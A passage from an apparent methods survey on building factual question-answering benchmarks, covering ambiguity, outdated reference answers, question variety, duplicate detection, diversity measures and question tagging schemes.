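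The highest reported rates of ambiguity come from questions about pictures. Ma and colleagues audited InfoSeek and a similar dataset, E-VQA, and found that 59% of E-VQA questions and 47% of InfoSeek questions were ambiguous.

| Missing constraint | E-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Place, or how precisely to state it | 27.5% | 30.3% |
| Attribute | 21.5% | 17.3% |
| Time | 10% | 2% |

The InfoSeek figures add up to 49.6%, slightly more than the total of 47%, possibly because some questions lack more than one constraint. Ma and colleagues trace most of the problem to automatic question writing. E-VQA's questions came from filled-in templates and InfoSeek's from database entries, and both methods dropped qualifiers. An ambiguous template such as "How big can this plant become?" produces an ambiguous question for every plant.

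These shares would be lower under Lee and colleagues' definition, because Ma and colleagues count a question as ambiguous if it could be answered with either "North America" or "United States", and such questions fall into the largest category in both sets. The repairs don't match the audit well. They reworded 48.5% of E-VQA questions, fewer than were labeled ambiguous in the audit, and 76.1% of questions in a subset of InfoSeek, far more than were labeled ambiguous.

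Ma and colleagues tested seven systems before and after the repairs. On E-VQA, no score moved by more than 1.2 points. On InfoSeek, a system called IBA rose from 34.5 to 42.4 and overtook another, ReflectiVA, which rose only from 37.3 to 38.1. But they had also corrected 39% of the InfoSeek answers, so the gains there can't be attributed to better wording alone.

In a smaller comparison, Ma and colleagues reworded 353 InfoSeek questions for which one system had already found the right Wikipedia article, and changed nothing else. The system's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 75.1%. Ambiguity seems to matter most when a system has the knowledge it needs. This probably explains why results changed little on E-VQA, where the first search result was the right article only 13% of the time, so most failures had nothing to do with the wording.

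### Turning causes into rules

SimpleQA's writing criteria address most of these causes. Writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", and "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". Questions about television, films, video games and sport usually had to name a point in time. For example, the answer to "Who is Meredith's partner in Grey's Anatomy?" can change with each new season, so the accepted version asks about season 13.

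These rules are easy to follow and to check. A reviewer can search a whole benchmark for questions that begin with "where" or "when" without knowing anything about the subjects. No such search finds an unclear entity or event, and those together make up a large share of the ambiguity in real questions. Take a question about the same television couple, Meredith and Derek:

| Version | What is still unclear |
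|---|---|
| When did they get married? | Who "they" are |
| When did Meredith and Derek get married? | Which Meredith and Derek, and whether to answer with a date, an episode or a season |
| In which season of Grey's Anatomy did Meredith and Derek get married? | Whether this means their informal wedding in season 5 or their legal one in season 7 |
| In which season of Grey's Anatomy did Meredith and Derek get legally married? | Nothing: the answer is season 7 |

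A writer can make the first two repairs by rereading the question, but the last requires knowing that there were two weddings. The search query that Min and colleagues started from already named the programme and asked for the season, so it would have passed SimpleQA's rules on wording. A writer who stops after finding the first wedding will not discover the problem. It helps to search for a second answer after finding the first, as the AmbigQA workers had to.

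Question writers can also remove ambiguity by asking for a less precise answer instead of adding detail. The first Harry Potter film had its premiere on 4 November 2001 and reached UK and US cinemas on 16 November, so "On what date did it come out?" has two answers. "In what year did it come out?" has only one, 2001, whichever event the reader has in mind. Lee and colleagues also treat a question as unambiguous if every reading leads to the same answer. Asking for the year makes the question easier, though, because more people know the year than the day.

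### Answers that go out of date

A question can be clear when someone writes it but have an outdated reference answer two years later. SelfAware, a dataset released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how a benchmark can penalise a model for a correct answer.

They examined five popular benchmarks, including SelfAware. A language model first picked out the time-sensitive questions, whose answers can change. An automatic search then looked up the current answers on Wikipedia and the wider web, and the researchers compared these with the reference answers. They found that, as of July 2025, 24% to 64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date, which is the estimate that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite. The lowest and highest figures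 came from Natural Questions and BoolQ, which were released within a few months of each other in 2019, so age alone doesn't explain the difference.

When people checked a sample of 105 search results, about 10% did not accurately reflect the pages the search had found, so some reference answers that look outdated may still be correct.

The tested models lost points because some benchmark answers were outdated. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with about 8% to 22% for the other seven models. GPT-4o-mini had also extracted the current answers from the search results, which may have raised its figure. But it makes sense that an old benchmark would understate a model's accuracy more if the model knows more about recent events.

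Builders can leave out questions whose answers change over time, tie them to a point in time, or recheck them later. Lee and colleagues did all three with a sample of 2,000 AmbigQA questions. They removed 321 whose answers change, rewrote 13 that used the future tense for events now past, and kept 28 whose answers they expected to stay the same for a long time, marking them for later checks. One of the 28 asks for the most populous country, a question whose answer in SelfAware had already become wrong.

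SimpleQA and ListQA have different rules for tying a question to a specific time. SimpleQA's writers could not simply add "as of 2023" to a question, because Wei and colleagues thought this would make the benchmark somewhat contrived. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran required ListQA's writers to include explicit time limits wherever relevant.

ListQA's rule conflicts less with SimpleQA's than it appears to, because it doesn't require the "as of" phrasing that SimpleQA bans. Anyone who in 2026 checks the answer to "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations as of 2024?" needs an old version of the list. ListQA's question about the branches that opened from 2000 to 2024 concerns past events, so a source with opening dates can still confirm the answer later. Answers to questions about a particular season of a television series can also be confirmed later.

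Some ListQA questions come close to the banned phrase. One asks for Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024, and the range ends in 2024 only because the benchmark's period does. This is hard to avoid with lists. A single fact can often be tied to a season or an election, but a list of nominations can grow every year. A slightly artificial date range seems better than a reference answer that will soon be incomplete.

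### The cost of precise questions

Precise questions can sound unnatural. One SimpleQA item asks for the first and last name of the woman whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985, whereas most people would ask who Comrie's wife was. The longer wording rules out surname-only answers and remains valid if he remarried. A benchmark made of such questions measures what a system knows, but is of little use for measuring how it handles the vague questions people usually ask.

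Extra detail can also make the answer easy to guess. Ma and colleagues rewrote the question about the bird as "Which season during the year is the mating period?" This has a single answer, but a system that knows nothing about birds has a one in four chance of guessing it. Sometimes the added detail gives the answer away completely, as in "What does the basketball player Billy Preston play?" Ma and colleagues therefore checked every repaired question and rewrote those that revealed the answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* goes further and requires answers that a reader would have no realistic chance of guessing in several attempts.

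A repair can also change what the question asks. One question in the visual sets asks when the Nuremberg Palace of Justice officially opened, with 1916 as the reference answer. The Wikipedia article gives only the construction dates, 1909 to 1916, and a building can open long after its completion. Asking when construction ended would fix the item but make it a different question, so Ma and colleagues, who made only minimal edits, left such cases alone. This is no obstacle when writing a new benchmark, which has no original questions to preserve, but it matters more to those who repair an existing benchmark and want to compare new scores with old ones.

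Some questions remain unclear even after careful repair. Two annotators at PhD-student level answered a sample of the repaired questions using only the relevant evidence. Their answers matched the reference on about 93% of E-VQA questions and 92% of InfoSeek questions, and some of the mismatches came from wording that was still ambiguous.

### Keeping ambiguous questions

Some builders keep ambiguous questions and record every reading. In AmbigQA, a system has to give all the plausible answers and a clarified question for each. The score for the answers combines precision, the share of the system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found:

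F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a benchmark accepts both 4 and 16 November 2001 as answers to when the Harry Potter film came out, and a system gives only 16 November. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 score is 0.67. If 4 November were the only reference answer, the system would score 0.

Builders can also keep both a vague and a precise version of a question. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025), a collection of questions about charts, photos and documents, includes 200 ambiguous questions along with clarified rewrites. A language model proposed the candidates and two annotators made the final selection. Having both versions lets a researcher measure how much of a system's failure is due to the vague wording.

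A list of readings can itself contain errors. Tang and colleagues corrected many of AmbigQA's lists. They required each clarified question to have exactly one answer that was also valid for the original question, and they counted clarifications with the same answer as one. For an entry about "the girl" in a ZZ Top music video, they split a clarification that still had three possible answers. For the song "Total Eclipse of the Heart", they merged four clarifications because the answer to all of them was its writer, Jim Steinman.

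Such errors probably affect scores. When Tang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to list every plausible answer, it scored an F1 of 68 out of 100 on the repaired set and 47 on 1,000 unrepaired AmbigQA questions. The repaired set is small and contains clearer cases of ambiguity, which may explain part of the gap.

Tang and colleagues also point out that a system can miss a reading because it overlooks the ambiguity or because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The answer to "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A system that knows both films should notice the ambiguity, but one that has only heard of the newer film cannot. To separate the two causes, they asked each model the clarified questions one at a time. For the ambiguous question, they then expected it to list only the answers it had reliably given. Without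 a step like this, scores on a benchmark that rewards complete lists don't show whether a system overlooked the ambiguity or knew too little to see it.

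## How do builders obtain varied questions, and how is variety measured?

SimpleQA contains 119 questions like "In which year was the municipality of Motavita, Boyacá, Colombia, founded?" That question is clear, since it names one place, asks for a year, and has a fixed answer (1816). Reviewers who look at one item at a time cannot see the repetition, so builders need rules and measures for the set as a whole.

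Questions can differ in at least seven ways, and a set that varies in one way can be narrow in another. The figures on writers in the table below come from *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), and those on wording come from *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022).

| What can vary | An example of concentration |
|---|---|
| Topic | SimpleQA: 19.8% science and technology, 16.4% politics |
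| Source | SimpleQA: Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of 4,326 questions |
| Answer type | SimpleQA: 32.8% dates, 24.1% people |
| Region | ListQA: 77.9% of questions concern the United States |
| Reasoning | SimpleQA Verified: only 7.3% of questions need several steps |
| Wording | Quoref, a reading test: about 59% of questions use phrases like "What is the name" |
| Writer | OpenBookQA, a science quiz: one person wrote 24% of the questions |

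Builders often claim variety without saying which kind they mean. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their builders presented as diverse. Only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Zhao and colleagues argue that builders should define the variety they want, choose something they can count, and check the finished set against the definition. They also warn against treating size as evidence of variety. For example, adding questions about another hundred Colombian towns to SimpleQA would make it larger but no more varied.

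### Why writers repeat a formula

Suppose a writer earns $10 for each accepted question. Finding a new subject, reading about it and writing a question takes 30 minutes, so the writer earns $20 an hour. Replacing Motavita in an existing question with the next town on the list takes five minutes, which raises the rate to $120 an hour. Each question made this way is sound, so a reviewer has no reason to reject it.

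SimpleQA's model-failure filter gave question writers another reason to write many similar questions. A writer who noticed that models don't know when small Colombian towns were founded could reliably pass the filter by asking about more of them. Haas and colleagues blame "misaligned rating incentives" for such clusters. They could not check this explanation, but it fits the pattern.

Question writers also repeat themselves without meaning to, which matters most when a few of them write most of a dataset. Geva and colleagues studied three datasets, including OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. CommonsenseQA had 132 writers, but the five most productive wrote about 70% of the questions. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise these five from the text of their questions. Its scores for the five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

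Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on writers whose questions it had not seen in training. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on the same number of randomly selected questions. To check whether the new writers had simply written harder questions, they took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question sets, so the model's errors had come more from unfamiliarity with the writer's habits than from a lack of knowledge. The third dataset, with 380 writers and over 400,000 examples, showed little of this effect.

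Benchmarks like SimpleQA have no training questions, so a system has less chance to learn the question writers' habits. But if one person writes a quarter of the questions, a quarter of the score still depends on that person's interests.

### How examples in the instructions steer writers

Some repetition comes from the examples that builders show to question writers. Parmar and colleagues examined the instructions for 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern among the examples, then counted it in the questions that the writers produced. On average, 73% of the examples and about 61% of the collected questions followed that pattern. In the part of MC-TACO that tests knowledge of how long events last, all three examples began with "how long", and 87.6% of the test questions followed the pattern.

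To test whether "how long" is just the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration: share of questions with "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Duration: number of different patterns | 4 | 10 |
| Reference of names and pronouns: share with "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
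| Reference of names and pronouns: number of different patterns | 5 | 9 |

Even without prompting, "how long" appeared in 38% of the questions, and the examples nearly doubled that share. The experiment was small, with ten participants writing five questions per task, and students may not behave like crowdworkers.

Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. On the six datasets where they compared two sizes of the same model, the smaller one scored about 9 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one about 4 points lower. Current systems are far larger, so the wording itself probably affects them less. The lack of variety is still a problem, because a test made of "how many field goals" questions covers only a small part of numerical reasoning.

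Leaving out the examples would remove the clearest way to explain a rule. Parmar and colleagues recommend using many varied examples, or keeping a growing pool of them and showing each writer a different random sample. The random sample seems better, because in five of the 14 datasets the pattern was more common in the collected questions than in the instructions, and those five had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues also advise builders to count word patterns during collection, when they can still change the instructions.

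### Caps, quotas and source material

A cap limits how much of a set can come from one writer or source. For *SyllabusQA*, Fernandez, Scarlatos and Lan (2024) recruited more than 200 people to write questions that students might ask about a course. Each person could write at most 14 questions per syllabus and 112 in total. The finished set has 5,078 questions, so nobody could write more than 2.2% of it.

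Capping the number of questions per writer costs money because every extra writer needs screening and training. Caps are more practical when qualified writers are easy to find, as they were for SyllabusQA, which needed people with a bachelor's degree. BioASQ needed biomedical experts and asked each of them for at least 50 questions instead of setting a cap.

SyllabusQA's limit of 14 applies to each writer separately. The 63 syllabi have about 81 questions each on average, and several writers can ask about the same professor's office hours. A cap on the total number of questions per syllabus would limit this repetition. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report no such cap for ListQA. Its 9,045 questions come from 3,765 tables. More than half of the tables supplied only one question each, but one supplied 28.

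A quota sets how many questions of each kind the builders want. SyllabusQA's writers had to produce two questions for each of seven types, from yes/no questions to ones that the syllabus cannot answer. *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, has a target of 50 questions per topic, which its builders selected from posts by real people. Each topic needs at least ten short, ten medium and ten long questions. It also needs at least ten that mention what the person has already tried and ten that do not, and at least ten that seek an explanation and ten that seek guidance.

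Because these minimums apply to one feature at a time, a topic could meet all of them without any long questions that seek guidance. Requiring ten questions for each combination would take 3 × 2 × 2 × 10 = 120 questions per topic instead of 50, so builders have to decide which combinations matter.

Strict quotas can also force writers to invent unnatural questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* set a target of about 20% for questions that combine several pieces of evidence in its PDF benchmark, MADQA, but did not strictly enforce the target.

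Varied source material may increase variety more than either kind of rule, since each new document gives a writer something new to ask about. SyllabusQA's syllabi came from 12 universities and 36 subjects. Varied sources don't guarantee varied questions, though, because a writer can still ask the same question, such as when the final exam is, about every syllabus.

### Finding near-duplicates

Builders usually look for repeated questions with two kinds of software. The first uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when the lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The builder picks a threshold and treats any pair of questions with a similarity above it as near-duplicates.

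The other method, TF-IDF, compares the words themselves and gives rare words more weight. In a common version, a word that appears in 800 of 1,000 questions gets a weight of ln(1000/800), or 0.22, while a word that appears in only eight gets ln(1000/8), or 4.8. The program then computes the cosine similarity of the weighted word lists, so two questions that share "Regional Transport Office" score as much more similar than two that share only "what is the".

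Haas and colleagues used both methods to turn SimpleQA into SimpleQA Verified.

| Step | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | | 4,326 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates by embeddings (threshold 0.77) | 224 | 2,871 |
| Remove near-duplicates by TF-IDF (threshold 0.4, with manual review) | 207 | 2,664 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use | 809 | 1,855 |
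| Balance answer types and topics | 637 | 1,218 |

Checks for conflicting sources and a final selection of hard questions then brought the set to 1,000.

The embeddings matched the Colombian questions even though some used "created" and others "founded". TF-IDF then found clusters that the embeddings had missed, including eight questions about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*. The rule on source pages removed more questions than both methods combined, and it is the easiest to apply because it needs no threshold. Because it limits pages rather than websites, a set that satisfies it can still rely almost entirely on Wikipedia.

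A similarity threshold from one project may not suit another. Haas and colleagues found that 0.77 worked well with Google's Gemini embeddings, but a different embedding model would give the same pair of questions a different similarity score. Similar questions also aren't always redundant, since a system can correctly answer when Motavita was founded but get the founding date of Tipacoque wrong.

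From each group of similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep one that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. This kept the benchmark hard, but it also favoured flawed items, since good models will usually be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.1 on the original set and 54.0 after the first five steps, but the effect of removing duplicates is hard to judge because the selection also made the set harder by design.

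Other builders report how similar their questions are on average. Fernandez and colleagues compared every pair of questions about the same syllabus using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how much of their wording they share in the same order. The average was 0.126, which they consider low.

An average over pairs can stay low even when many questions are repeated. A syllabus with 80 questions has 3,160 pairs. If every question appeared exactly twice, only 40 of those pairs would be duplicates, and they would raise the average from 0.126 to about 0.137. Checking whether each question has at least one close match in the set is more informative.

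*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured repetition among its own 15,000 questions about PDF documents and in several other benchmarks. It counted a question as repeated if another in the same benchmark had an embedding similarity to it of at least 0.8. It also kept the number of questions compared the same across benchmarks, because a question is more likely to have a close match among 15,000 others than among 1,000.

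| Benchmark | Documents | Questions | Questions per document | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VELD-QA | 5,859 | 15,000 | 2.6 | 2.55% |
| LongDocURL | 396 | 2,325 | 5.9 | 11.69% |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 135 | 1,082 | 8.0 | 29.43% |

Sourati and colleagues see this as support for investing in human writers. But people wrote all the questions in MMLongBench-Doc, which has the highest rate of the three benchmarks, and not all of those in LongDocURL. The number of questions per document fits the figures better, although three benchmarks are too few to be sure.

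Repeated questions also reduce variety less in these benchmarks than in SimpleQA, because "What was the revenue in 2023?" is a different task for each company's report. Fernandez and colleagues accept similar questions about different syllabi for the same reason.

### Counting patterns and effective topics

Questions with little wording in common can still require the same work. Sourati and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 label each question with the reasoning operations it needs, its constraints and the form of its answer. Each distinct combination counts as one task pattern. "Which region had the highest sales in 2023?" and "Which drug had the most side effects in adults?" might share a pattern because both require finding a maximum, applying one condition and returning a name.

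VELD-QA has 2,858 patterns, more than any other benchmark in its paper's comparison. Larger sets naturally have more patterns, so the paper also counted them in 733 questions from each benchmark. In these equal samples, VELD-QA had 15.6% more patterns than MMLongBench-Doc and 10.1% more than LongDocURL, but fewer than M-LongDoc and XL-DocBench. VELD-QA repeated its questions less than either of those two, so pattern counts and repetition rank the benchmarks differently. M-LongDoc and XL-DocBench were both written with the help of automatic methods, which again weakens the case that human writers explain the variety.

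A count of patterns or topics treats a topic with one question the same as a topic with a thousand. The effective number of topics corrects for this. *GRAB* (2025), a benchmark on topics in financial disclosures, gives the formula, in which p is the share of each topic:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

effective number = exp(H)

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the shares are spread. Suppose a benchmark has four topics, with 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the questions. Each topic contributes −p ln p to H, where p is its share, so the contributions are 0.347, 0.347, 0.260 and 0.260. H is their sum, 1.213, and exp(1.213) is about 3.4, so the set is as varied as one with 3.4 equally large topics. Four equal shares would give exactly 4, and a set with nearly all its questions about one topic would give a value close to 1.

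Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe ListQA's coverage as "60+ countries", but 7,049 of its 9,045 questions concern the United States. Fifteen other countries have about 120 questions each, and the rest share about 200. By the same calculation, the effective number of countries is also about 3.4.

A high effective number doesn't prove that the questions are varied, because the formula ignores repetition within a category. SimpleQA's five answer types (dates, people, numbers, places and other) have an effective number of 4.6 out of a possible 5, but 119 of its questions are about when Colombian towns were founded.

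When a set has no topic labels, software can group its questions or answers automatically. *ASTRA-QA* (2026), a benchmark of abstract questions about documents, sorts the answers in each dataset into 50 clusters by their embeddings and computes the entropy of the cluster sizes. To compare datasets fairly, it uses 500 questions from each. The entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread across the clusters, but it reveals little about breadth because the program forms the clusters separately for each dataset. A dataset about tax law alone could score as high as one that covers many subjects.

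Other measures need no categories. The Vendi Score uses the similarities between texts to estimate how many truly different ones a set contains. *emb-diversity* (2026), which describes a tool for such measures, tested it on samples of 1,000 lines, first of news alone and then with other kinds of text mixed in. The score rose with every addition. This shows that it responds to large differences, but not whether it would reveal one cluster of 119 questions among 4,326.

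### Why repeated questions shrink the sample

If a system knows when one Colombian town was founded, perhaps because it has read a good list of them, it probably knows about others as well. Each extra question in such a group therefore adds less information than a question on a new subject. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates the loss. For n questions in groups of m, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group,

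effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270. It would be 1,000 if the correlation were 0 and 100 if the correlation were 1.

A system that gets 50% on 1,000 independent questions has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. If the questions are not independent and the effective sample size is only 270, the margin is about 6 points, so a 4-point lead over another system could easily be due to chance.

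At the same correlation, the 119 Colombian questions give about as much information as three independent ones. They still count as 119 in the average, so a system that got all the dates right would score 2.7 points higher than an otherwise equal system that got none right.

In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), AI systems wrote 420 questions for one another. A person read them all and found only 346 distinct tasks; six questions were versions of the same bat-and-ball puzzle, and seven asked how to change a flat tire. The repetition favoured none of the systems, since all of them answered every question, but it made the usual margins of error too narrow.

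Builders can account for related questions without estimating a correlation. Sourati and colleagues recalculated the score 10,000 times, each time drawing whole documents at random with all their questions. The spread of those scores gives a margin of error that accounts for the grouping. The same method would work for questions grouped by writer or source page, if the builders record them.

### The case for and against balancing

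Haas and colleagues removed 637 questions to balance answer types first and topics second. They reasoned that a set with many dates unfairly penalises a model that is weak only on dates. The mix of questions can also change which system scores higher. If system A answers 60% of date questions and 40% of all others correctly, while system B answers 45% of every type correctly, A scores higher only when dates make up more than a quarter of the set.

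| Share of date questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 32.8%, as in SimpleQA | 46.6% | 45% |
| 20%, with five equal types | 44% | 45% |

Neither ranking is wrong, and which one is more useful depends on how often people ask for dates. An equal split is no more likely to match that frequency than the original split. Balancing makes a set less like real use whenever real use is uneven. HelpBench has this problem too, because it takes questions from real people but sets minimums that change their proportions.

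SimpleQA's writers made up its questions and looked for ones that models would fail, so the set was never a sample of real use. Removing some of its dates therefore made it only slightly less realistic. The same change would reduce realism much more in a set drawn from search logs. Parmar and colleagues point out that nobody has a collection of natural questions for complex reasoning, so builders can't measure how far their sets differ from natural questions.

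Builders can balance a set without removing questions by publishing a score for each category and letting readers weight the categories to suit their purpose. Equal weights give the same balance as removing questions until every category is the same size. However, giving a small category a large weight makes the total score less certain.

Balance also depends on which categories the builders chose. Haas and colleagues consider science and technology over-represented in SimpleQA, where it has 858 questions and art has 550. But Wei and colleagues chose to treat science and technology as one category. If it were split evenly in two, each half would have about 430 questions, fewer than art. ListQA's eight categories include separate ones for entertainment and movies but none for science, so a perfect balance across them would still leave science out.

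The effective number of topics has the same weakness. Splitting the largest topic in the earlier example into two topics of 25% each raises the effective number from 3.4 to 4.8 without adding any questions.

Zhao and colleagues give an example from outside question answering, the Broad Twitter Corpus. Its builders describe it as diverse, and it has posts from six English-speaking countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland, Canada and Australia). It leaves out Botswana and Singapore, where English is also widely used. Measuring balance across the six countries could not reveal the omission.

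Zhao and colleagues therefore ask builders to justify their categories as well as count them, and to compare a new set with existing ones using more than one measure. Publishing the raw counts also helps. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran list the number of questions for every country, so readers can see how the questions are distributed across the "60+ countries".

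## How are question tags defined and applied?

Question tags are labels for properties such as topic and answer type. Haas and colleagues could balance SimpleQA by these two properties only because each question was already tagged with both. Builders use tags to see which types of question are still rare and ask writers for more of them. They also use tags to report a score for each type, which can show that a system does well on people and badly on dates. Users can filter a set by tag, for example to keep only questions with numeric answers. Tags must be assigned during writing to guide the writers, but tags added years later work just as well for scoring and filtering.

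### Six families of tags

Most tags belong to one of six families. The table applies them to SimpleQA's question about the number of UN Volunteers in 2019. SimpleQA records only the first two, and the rest are examples of tags a builder could add.

| Family | What the tag records | Possible tag for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The subject | Politics |
| Answer type | The kind of answer wanted | Number |
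| Reasoning | The steps or skills needed | Single fact |
| Evidence type | Where the answer is found | Text on a web page |
| Difficulty | How demanding the question is | Hard, if most tested models miss it |
| Time range | The period it concerns | 2019 |

In 2002 Li and Roth devised six broad answer types, such as location and number, and 50 narrower ones for questions from TREC, an early contest for search and question-answering systems. The labels were meant to help a system recognise the kind of question and pass it to a suitable solver. *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (Xu, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) used topic tags for a similar purpose, labelling the 7,787 school science questions in a benchmark called ARC. One question asks how a golf ball's measurable properties would change on the Moon, and the tag "gravitational pull" hints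 that the ball's weight changes but its density does not. Adding predicted tags raised a system's accuracy by 1.7 points.

An answer type can also determine the format of the reference answer. For *MKQA* (2020), a set of search questions in 26 languages, annotators first chose a type, such as date, entity or yes/no, and then entered the answer in the format for that type. A wrong tag could therefore lead to an answer in the wrong format.

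Reasoning tags are the least standardized type of question tag. In *QA Dataset Explosion*, Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets and found that nearly every paper sorted a small sample of its questions by the skills they need, but the categories were too different to compare. Two earlier groups had proposed general schemes. One lists skills such as object tracking, analogy and punctuation, while the other has separate categories for operations like comparison, for arithmetic, and for linguistic features like negation.

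Rogers and colleagues propose five dimensions instead: inference, retrieval, interpreting the input, modelling the world that a text describes, and combining several steps. Every question has a place on each dimension. Answering "John wears white, Mary wears black. Who wears darker clothes?" requires both understanding the word "darker" and drawing an inference, so having to choose either "language" or "inference" from a flat list would be arbitrary.

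Many builders avoid this work by sorting questions by their first word. In one study that Rogers and colleagues cite, about 22.5% of the questions in 60 datasets were "what" questions. This category tells us little, because a "what" question can ask for a colour, a country or a day, and the first word describes the answer, not how to reach it.

Evidence tags record whether the answer is in a supplied passage, somewhere on the web, or in common knowledge such as the colour of bananas. Difficulty is a scale, unlike the other tag families. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), GPT-4o scored each question on one kind of demand at a time, using a written description of six levels, from 0 to 5. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the resulting collection has 18 scores for each of 16,108 questions, or 289,944 in all, which is more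 than most teams could pay people to assign.

### One label or several

Three recent projects differ in how many tags they allow per question. The Qatar Computing Research Institute's *NativQA Question Type Annotation Tutorial* covers questions about everyday life in particular places. *HakushoBench* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,053 questions about charts and tables in Japanese government reports. *MMOU* (Goel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) contains 20,000 video questions that require both sound and picture.

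| | NativQA | HakushoBench | MMOU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tags describe | What the person wants to know | What makes the question hard | Skills needed |
| Number of tags | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Tags per question | Exactly one | One or more | All that apply |
| Average per question | 1 | 1.9 | About 3 |

When each question gets exactly one tag, the tag shares add up to 100% and each question counts towards one score. Annotators then need a rule for questions that fit two tags. QCRI tells them to choose the main information need and ignore the question word, so "What is the process to renew my ID card?" is procedural, although it begins like a request for a fact. Annotators may still disagree on which need is the main one. For example, "Is cricket or football more popular in Dhaka?" fits both "comparative" and "preference or popularity".

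If a question can have several tags, annotators don't have to choose just one, but the categories overlap. HakushoBench's most common tag, "Global", means that the answer requires information from several parts of the image. It applies to 85% of the questions, including 95% of those tagged "Multi-hop", which need several steps. A model could therefore score low on multi-hop questions because they need several steps or because the information is spread across the image. Only 30 multi-hop questions lack the "Global" tag, too few to separate the two explanations.

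MMOU's tag definitions have a similar problem. "Sequential" questions ask about the order of key events in a video, and "temporal understanding" questions ask about the order of particular events, so two careful annotators could easily tag the same question differently. Goel and colleagues also tag every MMOU question as "audio-visual understanding". This is a requirement for inclusion in the benchmark, so the tag can't distinguish one group of questions from another.

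### Nested labels, "other" and tie-breaking rules

Tags can form a flat list or a tree. Xu and colleagues used a tree with six levels, in which "Matter" contains "Changes of State", which in turn contains "Boiling". Annotators chose the most specific label available and gave 16% of the questions two labels. A tree lets a team store narrow labels and report broad ones. It also reduces the need for a catch-all label. When no narrow label fitted a question about the best material for water-resistant shoes, the annotators moved up one level and chose "Properties of Materials".

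Flat lists of tags usually need an "other" tag, or annotators will force odd questions into the wrong category. The share of questions tagged "other" also shows how complete the list is. It is 6% in HakushoBench and 18% among SimpleQA's answer types, which suggests that SimpleQA could use at least one more type. QCRI's "other or unclear" tag combines clear questions that fit no category, which show a gap in the scheme, with unclear questions, which need rewriting.

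A fixed order of precedence settles ties between tags more firmly than asking what a question mainly needs. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) let annotators list several reasoning tags in order of importance. Two of the tags, "linguistic matching" and "multi-hop", fitted so many questions that they would have crowded out the rest. Annotators therefore had to put any other suitable tag first, so a question that needs a formula and some word matching became "algebraic, linguistic".

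### A scheme of four tags

Suppose the builder of a factual benchmark wants one reasoning tag per question.

| Tag | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Lookup | One of the sources linked to the item states the answer |
| Combination | The answer follows from facts in two or more linked sources |
| Calculation | The solver has to count or do arithmetic |
| Other | The question is clear, but no other tag fits |

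Annotators choose tags based on the linked sources, even if they know of another page that makes the question easier. If several tags fit, they choose Calculation over Combination, and Combination over Lookup. They send unclear questions back to the writer instead of tagging them "Other".

"In which year was the municipality of Motavita founded?" is tagged Lookup because it links to a page that gives the year, 1816. "How many more career sacks did Clay Matthews III record than Clay Matthews Jr.?" links to a page for each player. Two tags fit this question because the solver needs both pages and then subtracts 69.5 from 91.5, but Calculation takes precedence.

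"Who recorded more career sacks, Clay Matthews Jr. or Clay Matthews III?" is borderline. An annotator who has read that the son overtook his father might choose Lookup, but the linked sources are the two players' pages, so the first rule excludes that tag. It is still unclear whether comparing two numbers counts as arithmetic. The scheme needs another sentence, for instance that a comparison that produces no new number is not a calculation, which would make the tag Combination.

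### Who assigns the tags

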